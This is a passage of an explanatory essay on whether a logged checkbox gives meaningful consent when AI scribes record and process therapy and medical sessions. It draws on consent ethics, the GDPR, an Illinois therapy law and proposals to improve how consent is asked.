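# Is logged checkbox consent meaningful when AI processes sensitive conversations?

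## What a consent checkbox records and what valid consent requires

An AI scribe is software that records and transcribes a conversation, then uses a language model to draft a note. Doctors and therapists use scribes to spend fewer hours on paperwork, and hosts of business meetings use similar tools. The share of Australian general practitioners using scribes rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025, according to figures in *Off the Record* (July 2026), by the Australian advocacy group Digital Rights Watch. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, offers its clinicians a scribe called Abridge in 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

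These conversations are private, so somebody normally has to agree before the recording starts. Often the only trace of that agreement is a ticked checkbox, which the software records in a consent log along with the time, the account and the wording shown. Valid consent must be informed, understood, voluntary and given by a person with the capacity and authority to give it. A ticked box is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent.

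### A therapist with 25 sessions a week

A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week might use an AI scribe that shows a box before each one labelled "I confirm the client has consented". She can't start recording until she ticks it, and the software logs the tick. This prompt is a per-use confirmation because it appears every time she uses the tool. Her tick is an attestation, a statement that another person has agreed. In a working year of 46 weeks, she makes 1,150 attestations.

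The therapist in this example is invented, but her 25 sessions a week are ordinary. In WNYC's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, Kym Tolson, a therapist who also consults for the scribe company Berries, described colleagues who carry 20 to 30 clients. Tolson said her own notes now take about two minutes per client, down from 15 to 20. Over 25 sessions, that saves about five and a half to seven and a half hours a week, so the invented therapist has good reason to hope that every client says yes.

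### Where the client's words go

Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that most commercial scribes work through the same stages. A microphone in the therapist's laptop or phone picks up both voices and whatever else is audible. The device converts the sound into digital data and sends it to servers that the vendor runs or rents. Some products send the audio live, but Noteless, the scribe that clinicians tried in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, uploads the recording when the session ends. In *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation*, clinicians recorded on their own phones. The phones sent encrypted audio to cloud servers in the United States and kept no copy.

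On the server, a speech-recognition model transcribes the audio, and other software labels the speakers. The labels are sometimes wrong, so a clinician's question can appear as the patient's statement. The transcript holds far more than a therapist would write by hand. Heidi Health, a scribe vendor, told the American Psychiatric Association (2025) that its product keeps emotional phrases word for word, such as "I just feel empty all the time." A language model then drafts a note from the transcript, following formatting instructions. SimplePractice, which sells practice software to therapists, says in *Understanding Note Taker* that its scribe also uses the client's previous progress note. The therapist corrects the draft and signs it.

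By then one session has produced audio, a transcript and a draft, and vendors differ in how long they keep each. Kaiser says it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and does not use the data to train AI models. SimplePractice deletes the audio once it has a transcript, and keeps the transcript for up to seven days or until the therapist signs the note.

According to SimplePractice's *Transcript retention FAQs*, the company by default keeps a copy of each transcript, with names, dates, places and contact details removed, for therapists who switch on the scribe on or after 17 June 2026. Retention is off by default for therapists who already used the scribe. The company studies the copies to refine the instructions it gives the language model, and says it does not train the model on them. This is a secondary use, meaning the conversation is used for something other than writing the client's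 note. The therapist can turn retention off for all her clients, for one client or for one session, but the client cannot turn it off. Because the company removes the link between a transcript and its source, it cannot find a given transcript again and turns down requests to delete one.

SimplePractice says nobody can trace these copies back to a client. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, are less confident about de-identified health data in general, because matching it with other datasets can fairly easily reveal whom a record describes. Therapy sessions look hard to de-identify, since an hour about one woman's divorce, illness and employer may identify her even without her name.

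Suppose, then, that the therapist in the example signed up in July 2026 to a scribe with these defaults and left the settings alone.

### What the log holds

When a therapist ticks the consent box for a session, the log records the time, her user account, the wording of the box and the fact that she ticked it. It may also record the appointment number. It does not record what she told the client, what the client answered or how long the client hesitated. It also does not show who else was in the room, whom the client talked about or what the retention setting was that day.

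Some of these gaps arise because the therapist should not start recording until the client agrees, so the scribe misses that exchange. Richard O'Brien, a Heidi user, pointed this out when he asked the company to have its consent pop-up add a line to the transcript. Because the therapist must tick the box before the scribe will start, the log also shows agreements but no refusals. When a client says no, the therapist leaves the box empty and writes her notes by hand, and the log looks the same as if she had forgotten to use the scribe. Model chart wording from the University of Calgary records these cases better, with separate entries for a patient who declines and for one who changes her mind partway through.

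A stock sentence can also describe more than took place. Madhavan, posting in the same thread as O'Brien (*consent to use AI scribe*), cited advice from Canadian doctors' medical protective association to explain the purpose of the recording, the privacy risks and the possible errors, then document the discussion. He wrote that, given the time constraints of a consult, he only asks for permission. He wanted a tick box that would add a paragraph to his notes describing the association's recommended process. That paragraph would record a longer conversation than the one he has time for. Chart entries about consent have already led to a lawsuit in California.

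### Who ticks, and about whom

Sometimes patients tick the box or sign for themselves. According to *Preparing to use Note Taker*, SimplePractice supplies a form that therapists can send to clients to read and sign. Patients in California who sign Hoag's *Consent to Use of AI Scribe* (2025) declare that they have read and understood the information, and their consent lasts until they withdraw it. Such forms record an act by the person whose words the AI processes, though one signature may have to cover years of appointments.

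In the therapist's office, the therapist asks for consent, the client answers aloud, and the therapist ticks the box. A spoken yes can be valid consent, and CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California physicians, treats it as legally sufficient. But the log records the therapist's action, so it is evidence of the client's consent only to the extent that the therapist asked properly and ticked the box truthfully.

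A consent checkbox does not record the consent of people who are discussed but absent. If a therapy client spends half the hour on her brother's drinking, he becomes an affected third party, someone whose details the AI scribe processes but who never gets to click. California's all-party consent rule requires everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it, but the brother is not in the conversation. Therapists have always heard about clients' relatives, but they could leave those details out of their notes. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that a full transcript includes the asides that physicians used to keep off the record. An absent colleague also becomes an affected third party when a meeting host clicks "agree" and the talk turns to his performance.

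All of this can happen in one session. The client signed a form in January, the therapist ticks the consent box today, and details of the brother's troubles go to the server.

### Five conditions, and how each can fail

Medical ethicists largely agree on what consent requires. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), list the usual elements as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself, which they analyse as authorisation. Any of these can be missing in the therapist's office without changing the checkbox log.

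Disclosure means telling the client what is relevant to her decision. The therapist says that the tool "takes notes for me" but doesn't mention that the vendor keeps a copy, perhaps because she never opened the settings. Clinicians cannot disclose what they do not know. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker and union negotiator, told reporters that when she asked about privacy safeguards, managers gave her assurances and declined to show her anything more. Kaiser says it records no one without their knowledge and consent.

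A client can also hear a full explanation and misunderstand it, for example by picturing a dictaphone in a drawer when the therapist has just described a company's server. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a survey of 55 patients in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic. Six said they understood this kind of AI "very well", and 28 chose "not really" or "not at all". The sample is small, and the patients rated their own understanding before any clinician had explained anything, so the figures show their starting point, not the effect of a good explanation.

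It is harder to notice when consent isn't voluntary. Gerke and Simon describe a patient, XY, who declines the scribe on a form promising that refusal will not affect care. At the visit, an assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor, who relies on the tool for documentation, asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, and then doesn't ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms might explain some new symptoms, as XY had planned to. If the therapist in the earlier example mentions that the scribe gives her evenings back, a client who likes her will find it awkward to refuse. Marcucci-Morris thinks such framing makes patients feel guilty about saying no. Digital Rights Watch points to more direct pressure from a Melbourne psychiatrist, who turned away new patients unless they accepted AI note-taking. Refusal is also practical only if someone has time to write the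 notes. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, examined 74 official documents that bear on scribes and found few that specify who has that time.

Capacity varies with the task and the day. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a patient who cannot make a treatment decision during an acute manic phase but can at other times. If the therapist's client arrives in that state, her "yes, fine, record it" may not be valid consent, even if the same words were valid a month ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that when a patient lacks capacity, similar rules pass the decision to a proxy or to the patient's advance directive. The checkbox doesn't record whether the client had capacity, or whether a proxy or directive decided for her.

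Authorisation is the least obvious condition. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a patient, John, who goes along with a treatment plan because the doctor has ordered it. John assents without using his own authority to permit the plan, much as a schoolchild submits to a punishment without authorising it. A client who shrugs and says "whatever you do here" may be doing the same. Authorisation is also limited in scope. Gerke and Simon describe a chiropractor who was convicted under the US wiretapping statute. His patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment. Similarly, a client who agrees to a note has not authorised the vendor's product research.

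### Two senses of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings, which explains why a ticked box can coexist with so many failures. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second, which they call effective consent, is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Such rules mostly govern the person who asks for consent, because a hospital can check what a doctor disclosed far more easily than what a patient understood.

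Autonomous authorisation and effective consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe a well-informed nineteen-year-old who decides to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form could count as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not. The therapist's tick resembles that signature, because she has met the clinic's rule if it requires a tick.

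The rule still has a legitimate purpose, because an institution that deals with thousands of people needs rules it can check. Faden and Beauchamp accept that fairness to professionals and the efficiency of care matter in setting such rules. But they insist that, other things being equal, one set of consent rules is morally better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, wrongly rejects fewer of them, and lets through fewer agreements that were not autonomous. By that standard, the therapist's checkbox is probably better than no prompt, since it reminds her to ask. It is hard to say whether it is better than a form the client signs, or a five-minute talk at intake, without knowing how many of the 1,150 ticks represent clients who understood and were free to refuse.

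*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) argues, chiefly about clinical research, that consent can be valid without being an autonomous authorisation, and proposes judging it as a fair transaction between the parties. On this model, a client who only partly understands how servers work might still give valid consent if the therapist treated her fairly. Consent would be invalid under either model if the therapist ticked the box without asking her.

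### What consent changes

The gap between the two senses matters because consent changes what one person may do to another. Hurd (1996) argues in *The Moral Magic of Consent* that a person who consents creates a right in somebody else. Consent, she wrote in a line Simons quotes in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, turns "a trespass into a dinner party" and "an invasion of privacy into an intimate moment". Similarly, recording a therapy session is a way of taking notes if the client consents, but without that consent the therapist has let a company listen in on a confidence.

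Hurd holds that this change requires a certain state of mind in the person who consents, though youth, insanity or duress can deprive that state of mind of its force. Hurd also distinguishes wrongdoing from blame. Someone who reasonably but falsely believes that another person has consented may be blameless and still have done wrong. The therapist's log is mostly evidence of her own belief. It may help to show that she acted in good faith, but it cannot supply a permission that the client never gave. Hurd's opponents, such as the philosopher Joan McGregor, hold that consent is something a person does, by words or conduct, and that private willingness is not enough. But the words or conduct must still be the client's. On either account, the therapist's tick is a report of the client's consent and could be false.

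People hold four main views on what a ticked consent box should count for. Some regard a clear, checkable record of agreement as sufficient. Others agree that consent should decide the matter but think clinics and vendors ask for it badly and should ask better questions. A third group would stop relying on the client's agreement and place legal duties on whoever handles the recording, regardless of what anyone ticked. A fourth would give the decision to groups or independent bodies, because conversations expose information about people who never see the box. They disagree partly about principle, but much of the disagreement is about evidence: whether people understand what they agree to, whether they read what they accept and whether repeated requests make them read less, what patients in clinics with scribes have actually agreed to, what a log can prove, and whether one person's confirmation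 can protect another.

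## The view that a recorded click is sufficient

On the simplest view, a client who ticks an empty box beside a clear request to record her session has consented. The clinic may rely on the tick without checking how carefully she read the request or what she thought she was agreeing to. Contract law treats signatures in much the same way. European privacy law and a 2025 Illinois statute on AI in therapy both accept ticked boxes on certain conditions. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2018) argue that valid consent requires less understanding than most ethicists suppose. Neither these laws nor Millum and Bromwich would accept every tick, and the therapist's own tick in the earlier example is one of the weakest.

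### Why a click might be enough

A positive act is easier to interpret than silence. If the therapist mentions the scribe and the client says nothing, the client may agree, may not have heard, or may be wondering how to object. If the client ticks an empty box herself, that removes most of the doubt. European Law Blog's *Unwrapping the consent box* (2020) summarises the Planet49 case, in which the European Union's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent because a user who leaves it alone has taken no active step.

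A record also gives outsiders something to check. Suppose a regulator visits the clinic two years later. The client may have forgotten the exchange, and the therapist has a reason to remember it favorably. With a log, the regulator can compare the dates of the ticks with the dates of the recordings and read the wording that was on the screen. The log may be wrong, but without one the regulator would have to rely on the memories of the client and the therapist.

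People also often permit things without studying them. Someone can lend a friend a car for an hour without asking what the errand is. A therapy client may care only that her therapist looks at her instead of a keyboard and that the notes are right, and she can choose not to hear about the servers.

Defenders of the click can then ask what should happen to people who say yes but understand little. A clinic that tested every client's understanding and switched off the scribe for those who failed would overrule people who wanted the scribe. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, who proposed the fair transaction model, similarly thought it unfair to exclude willing people from medical studies with a favourable balance of risks and benefits, according to PRIM&R's *From the director: informed consent, fair transaction and fond remembrance*. If the clinic instead gave up the scribe altogether, the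 therapist would go back to writing all her notes herself.

This last argument works better for low-risk research than for therapy. Miller and Wertheimer wanted the required level of understanding to vary with the risks, and they relied on other protections, including good-faith explanation and regular ethics review. A clinic that has a checkbox and no outside review is adopting their conclusion without all the protections they relied on. It could also explain the tool better and still let the client decide, which would avoid both paternalism and giving up the scribe.

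### Ticked boxes in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists ticking a box on a website as an example.

Health information has stricter rules. Article 9 bans organisations from processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a). A clinic may be able to use a different exception, so the consent rules matter most when it relies on consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, explains in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that explicit consent needs an express statement. A website can obtain one with Yes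 and No boxes and the words "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data". The sentence "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" would not be enough, because a client can know about the recording without permitting it.

It also matters who ticks the box. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Orange România, a mobile phone company whose contracts stated that customers had agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents. According to the court's press release, the company had ticked the relevant box before customers signed. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 November 2020, C-61/19, Orange România* notes that staff sometimes ticked it. The court held that a box the company ticks before the customer signs does not give valid consent, according to European Law Blog.

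The therapist's box, "I confirm the client has consented", has a similar weakness. Her client did say yes aloud, and the EDPB accepts that a spoken statement can be explicit consent, but it warns that an organisation may struggle to prove that such a statement met all the conditions. Article 7(1) puts that burden on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here that would normally be the clinic, and the only record of the client's consent is its own therapist's tick.

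The regulation doesn't prescribe a form of proof. For online consent, the EDPB suggests keeping details of the session in which the person agreed, documentation of the consent process at the time, and a copy of the information shown. Pointing to a correctly configured website is not enough. An organisation should also avoid collecting more data than the proof requires, which is a reason not to record every consent conversation in full. The therapist's log would fall short because it doesn't record what she told the client.

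Even a perfect record of the client's own tick may not establish valid consent if she wasn't free to refuse. The EDPB considers consent invalid when people suffer for withholding it, and it doubts that employees can usually refuse their employers freely. An employer who records staff meetings with an AI tool could collect a tick from every attendee and still lack valid consent. By contrast, the EDPB gives an example in which employees can validly consent to being filmed in their office, because anyone who prefers not to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere.

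Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB describes a music festival that collects marketing consent with one click but makes customers phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw it. That breaks the rule, and so would a clinic that collected consent through a checkbox on its website but made clients phone reception to withdraw it.

However, the GDPR does not require a tick before every session. In principle an organisation can ask once, though the EDPB recommends refreshing consent at suitable intervals. A new purpose needs a new consent. If the client has agreed to note-taking and the vendor later starts keeping transcripts for product research, her old tick doesn't cover the change, and neither would more ticks with the old wording.

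### The duty to read

Contract law comes closer to the pure form of the view. Under the "duty to read", people who sign a contract are generally bound by it whether or not they read it. The classic English case is *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café, bought a cigarette vending machine on an order form with a harsh clause in small print. The machine broke down, and the court held her to the clause because she had signed the form and the seller had not misled her.

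American courts apply a similar rule to people who click "I agree", if the website gave them fair notice of the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold users to terms they could see only by scrolling below the download button, because clicking "download" did not show that they had agreed to those terms.

The rule makes sense because a seller can see a customer's signature but can't know what the customer was thinking. If customers could escape a bargain by proving that they hadn't read it, careful readers would be worse off than careless ones. But the duty to read settles who bears a loss when a deal goes wrong. It can make L'Estrange pay for a broken machine whether or not she ever decided to accept that risk. A therapist is also more than a seller, so her client can reasonably expect her to mention anything important about the recording.

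European privacy law adopts only part of the contract rule. The EDPB holds that a person cannot agree to a contract and consent to data processing with the same click, and that accepting general terms does not count as consent to the use of personal data.

### The Illinois therapy Act, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, deals directly with recorded therapy. It lets licensed professionals use AI for "supplementary support", which includes preparing therapy notes. Its definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers and counsellors but excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist's AI scribe appears to fall outside the Act's consent rules.

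Section 15 applies when a therapist uses AI for such support and records or transcribes the session. She must first inform the client, or the client's legal representative, in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. If she only says aloud that the software "takes notes for me", she has not complied.

The Act's list of required disclosures does not include the vendor's name, the storage period or secondary use. A notice reading "An AI tool transcribes our sessions and drafts my notes" would seem to satisfy the disclosure clause even if the vendor keeps a copy. But the Act also requires the client's informed and specific consent, so a lawyer could argue that consent to drafted notes does not cover product research. The therapist also remains responsible for the system's data use, whatever the client ticked.

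The Act defines consent as a "clear, explicit affirmative act" that communicates the client's written agreement. The agreement may be electronic, so a ticked box can count. Consent must also be freely given and revocable. The Act does not specify how the client revokes it or how often the therapist must ask, so one signed form could cover later sessions until she revokes consent.

Three exclusions follow. The first covers acceptance of broad terms of use that describe AI along with unrelated information, so a clinic can't get consent for an AI scribe through general terms that also cover cancellation fees and parking. The second covers hovering over, muting, pausing or closing digital content, so a clinic can't treat a dismissed pop-up as consent. The third covers any agreement obtained through deceptive actions, which can invalidate even a correctly logged tick, for example if a receptionist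 falsely told the client that the recording never left the building.

The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and circumstances. The Act does not specify whether a month of unlawful recordings, about 100 sessions for the invented therapist, would be one violation or 100.

The table below shows how the Act and the GDPR's rules on explicit consent apply to some common designs. The Illinois column is an interpretation of the Act's text, and a court could read the text differently.

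| What happens | Illinois Act | GDPR explicit consent |
|---|---|---|
| Client reads a separate written notice about the AI tool and ticks an empty "I consent" box | Passes, if she is free to refuse and can revoke | Passes, if she is informed, free to refuse and can withdraw as easily |
| Client accepts general terms that mention AI | Fails | Fails |
| Client closes a banner about AI | Fails | Fails |
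| Client submits a form with the box already ticked | Probably fails, for lack of a clear affirmative act | Fails |
| Therapist ticks "client has consented" after a spoken yes | Fails, unless the client has also agreed in writing | The spoken yes may be valid, but the tick is weak proof |
| Client ticks a clear box after hearing that she will lose her appointment otherwise | Probably fails, because she was not free to refuse | Probably fails, for the same reason |

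For the therapist in Illinois, then, the client's signed form does the legal work, not the tick before each session.

### How little a client may need to understand

Both laws require informed consent, but that requirement doesn't settle how much the client has to understand. On the usual view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a patient is sufficiently informed if she receives full disclosure and fully understands it. Many participants in medical research don't meet this standard. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), Millum and Bromwich point out that if the usual view were right, researchers would be experimenting on large numbers of people without valid consent, and there ought to be an outcry. They think the lack of outcry may be justified.

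Millum and Bromwich base their argument on two cases. In the first, a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and warns him that there may be unknown risks. The drug also has risk C, which nobody has discovered yet. The volunteer agrees, and his consent seems valid. In the second, the researcher tells him the same things but knows about risk C and hides it, and his consent seems invalid. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, so a gap in his understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich argue that the researcher who hides risk C takes control of his decision.

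They conclude that disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Disclosure prevents that kind of control. The person who asks for consent must therefore disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also explain it in language he can follow, because jargon can also keep him from learning it.

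The person who consents has much less to do. He must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. Otherwise, he isn't consenting at all. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood and he thinks she is asking about something else, his "yes" doesn't give her permission. But he can give permission without understanding the risks. Gopal Sreenivasan similarly rejects the idea that valid consent requires people to understand the standard disclosure in *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded University of Oxford seminar.

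This is the best philosophical support for the view that a click is sufficient. A client who knows that the tick permits a recording, that she may leave the box empty, and roughly what the recording involves could give valid consent without reading anything more. But she may need to know more about the recording than it first appears, because Millum and Bromwich hold that consent changes the duties of particular people about a particular act. In their example, Yusef agrees to let Shannon kiss him. His consent doesn't permit anyone else to kiss him, or Shannon to cut his hair. By the same reasoning, the vendor's own research needs a further permission, which the client cannot give unless she knows about the research.

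### Authorising what one would refuse

With a standard this low, people may authorise things they would reject if they understood them. Millum and Bromwich discuss a patient, Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor take a muscle sample from his arm with a needle. He skips the chance to look at the equipment and imagines the thin needle used for blood tests. The biopsy needle is much larger, and he would have refused if he had seen it.

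They argue that whether Vincent consented depends on what he and the doctor communicated. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he permitted the large one, even though it would have put him off. If he took her to mean the thin needle while she meant the large one, communication failed and he permitted neither. Likewise, a client who agrees to a "recording" may mean whatever method the clinic uses, or only a dictaphone that stays in the room.

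Millum and Bromwich accept that some people will validly consent to things they would have refused had they known more. Nobody knows everything about an act in advance, so if consent were invalid whenever a missing fact would have changed the decision, very little consent would be valid. They add that professionals have a separate duty to help people decide well, and that this duty grows with the stakes. Their example is Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant, then agrees to it. He may have understood enough to waive his rights, but it would still be wrong to enrol him without checking that he understands the risks.

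That reply defends the theory but weakens the case for relying on the checkbox. A leaked transcript about an affair or a drug habit can do lasting damage, so a therapist who sees her client tick the box without looking should probably stop and talk to the client. The click might be valid consent and still not be enough to justify going ahead.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, thinks valid consent itself requires more. He describes a medic who shares no language with a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic could instead wait for engineers, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee, or prop up the building, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic can mime only the option of moving the refugee, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

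The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee understands the proposal to move them, so Millum and Bromwich's conditions appear to be met. Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up is still invalid because the refugee knows nothing of the paralysis or the alternatives, and that the medic must instead act in the refugee's best interests. Millum and Bromwich could answer that the medic's duty of care already explains this. But Dougherty seems right that the refugee hasn't accepted a risk of paralysis by approving a mime. His requirement is also modest, since it covers only major risks, benefits and alternatives. A therapy client would probably need to know that a company will receive the recording and that she can have the session without being recorded, but she wouldn't need to know how the company encrypts the file.

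In *When understanding fails*, Pinto offers a different test, which is that people must understand when a request breaks the norms of the medical practice they know. Pinto's example is Covid vaccine trials that raised the dose until participants fell ill, which no one expects from a doctor. Therapy clients expect what they say to stay with the therapist. A client who ticks the box without realising that a company gets the audio doesn't know that the request breaks this norm, so her consent would probably fail Pinto's test.

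Another difficulty arises even on Millum and Bromwich's own terms. Their disclosure rule covers only what the person asking for consent knows. In their 2021 article, a researcher who has missed published reports of a risk fails in her duty to keep up with her field, but the volunteer's consent is still valid. The therapist who never opened her settings is in much the same position, but the vendor knows its own retention default. If the client's tick is meant to permit the vendor's research as well as the therapist's notes, the vendor is also asking for the client's consent. By leaving out a fact that would have changed her answer, it would take control of her decision, just as the researcher who hid risk C did.

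## The view that consent can be repaired by asking better

People who want to repair consent agree that the client should decide whether the scribe records her. They object to how the clinic asks: the therapist, rather than the client, ticks a box beside one vague sentence, and that tick covers both the note and the vendor's research. The proposed repairs range from a message before the appointment to a system that lets each client choose how often she is asked. Several come from biobanks, which store people's tissue and data for studies that nobody has planned yet.

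### Permission to set an expectation aside

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill supply much of the theory behind this view. *How to rethink informed consent* (online 2012), a chapter of their 2007 book, criticises the "conduit/container" model of communication, in which information simply flows from one person to another. On that model, the client is informed once she has received enough facts about the scribe from her therapist, so a ten-page privacy notice would inform her very well. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of the book, explains that they think the model leaves out the active part both people play in communication. The speaker has to suit her words to the listener, who may doubt them, misunderstand them or draw her own conclusions.

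Manson and O'Neill also give a different explanation of why consent is needed. People have obligations to one another, such as not cutting each other, and a surgeon asks a patient to waive that obligation for one operation. How demanding the consent should be depends on what the patient is waiving, so open-heart surgery requires more than taking a pulse. For personal information, Manson and O'Neill look at what people do with it instead of sorting it into private and public kinds. *Consent as a compositional act* applies the idea to research data, arguing that whoever asks for consent should work out what people legitimately expect and tell them where the project might depart from it.

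The prompt "I confirm the client has consented" doesn't mention what the client expects. A therapy client normally expects that only her therapist will hear her, that the therapist's notes will be the only record, and that people will use her words only for her care. The scribe in the example departs from all three. On Manson and O'Neill's account, the prompt should ask her about each departure in ordinary language.

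This does not mean they want longer forms. Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent* quotes their hope that the "juggernaut" of consent requirements will be "reformed and reduced". O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, warns that detailed forms backfire if patients and doctors come to see consent as box-ticking. She thinks consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. She therefore recommends a short, accurate explanation, with more detail for those who want it, and an easy way to withdraw. She reasons that patients who could ask for more and don't have judged that they know enough, and that patients who can withdraw whenever they like know that nobody is forcing them. That last inference seems doubtful in therapy, where a client may keep quiet to avoid disappointing her therapist.

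The short explanation still has to describe the act in the relevant terms. O'Neill discusses Alder Hey, a British hospital where some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill sides with the parents, because a person can agree to one description of an act without seeing what it implies. Similarly, a client can agree to "help with my notes" without agreeing to send a recording to a company.

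### Before the visit and at it

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI scribes at a New York health system, recommends telling patients about the scribe before the visit and again immediately before it starts. The study's interviews with clinicians show why telling patients once isn't enough. One physician suggested that few people want to refuse a doctor face to face, but added that people also agree to advance forms without reading them. Another preferred to ask when pressing the record button, because anything else felt "sneaky".

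In the therapist's clinic, a new client would get a message a few days before her first session. It would name the vendor, describe the recording and let her decline by reply, without her therapist watching. At the session, the therapist would ask whether she had any questions and was still happy to go ahead. Lawrence and colleagues would also keep this request separate from the general consent-to-treatment form.

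The therapist can then check the client's understanding by asking her to explain the plan back. Clinicians call this method teach-back, and researchers have tested it in trials. The therapist might say, "I want to be sure I explained this properly. Where does the recording go?" If the client answers "onto your laptop", the therapist can correct her before recording anything. This wording makes the exchange a test of the therapist's explanation rather than of the client. Teach-back also follows from Manson and O'Neill's picture of communication, since a therapist who only talks can't tell what the client has understood.

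Teach-back works only if the therapist knows the correct answers. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports interviews with 17 family doctors around Toronto. One recalled patients asking about data storage and access, and did not feel confident answering fully. A clinic that adopted teach-back would first have to train its staff on where the recordings go.

### Separate choices for separate uses

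Drafting a note and improving a product are different uses, so the client should be able to allow one and refuse the other. A clinic could offer this choice with little new technology by asking each client and setting the existing retention switch to match.

The question about research could stay fairly general. In the discussion printed after her paper, O'Neill called it absurd to require specific consent for every use of anonymised data, but she wanted people to know from the outset about any secondary use. On that view, the client needn't approve each of the vendor's experiments but must know that the vendor will run some. This argument is weaker for therapy transcripts, because they are hard to anonymise.

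Lawrence and colleagues recommend keeping the scribe off until the patient opts in. They also suggest letting patients accept it for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. That could suit a family doctor's practice, but patients don't always keep to the reason for the appointment. Someone who came for a blood-pressure check may start to talk about her drinking. For the therapist, the rule would exclude every session, so her clients would need a finer choice, such as allowing recording in ordinary sessions but not in those about a past assault.

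Some doctors already make this choice on the patient's behalf. One of the Toronto-area physicians usually didn't mention the scribe at very sensitive appointments if it was new to the patient, to avoid adding to their stress. This spares patients an awkward question, but the doctor has to guess which subjects each patient finds sensitive.

A pause control that both people can see would handle subjects nobody predicted. The same physician described a patient who agreed to the scribe and later asked for it to be turned off. Another physician's patient did not want a very sensitive matter recorded, even after the physician promised to delete the recording. In the therapist's office, the control might be a button on the table with a light that shows when the scribe is recording. Either person could press it to pause, and the therapist would restart the recording only with the client's agreement.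 Pressing the button should probably also erase the last minute or so, since a client may realise she wants privacy only after she has begun to speak.

### Choices that can change

A biobank asks people to consent when they join, long before anyone knows which studies will use their samples. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) propose a website or app through which participants can see how researchers use their samples, agree to new studies and change earlier answers. Someone could withdraw from one kind of research without leaving the biobank. Software would attach each person's choices to their data as machine-readable rules, so anyone who received the data would also receive the rules.

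Kaye and colleagues developed dynamic consent with three biobanks in Oxford. Teare, Prictor and Kaye report in *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (2020) that several projects had tried it over 12 years. *Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health Data* discusses extending it to patients' electronic records.

A therapy client with such a page could see which sessions the scribe recorded and whether the vendor kept any transcripts. She could switch off recording from the next session, or allow notes but stop the vendor from keeping transcripts. If the vendor later wanted to use transcripts for a new purpose, it would ask her through the page.

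The client could not use the page to control the copies that the vendor in the example keeps, because the vendor removes the link between each copy and her. If the vendor kept the link, she would have more control, but the copies would be less anonymous. If it doesn't, the clinic should tell her, before she agrees, that she can't withdraw this permission. Kaye and colleagues would presumably prefer to keep the link, because they think advances in data collection are making anonymity harder to guarantee.

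### Choosing how to be asked

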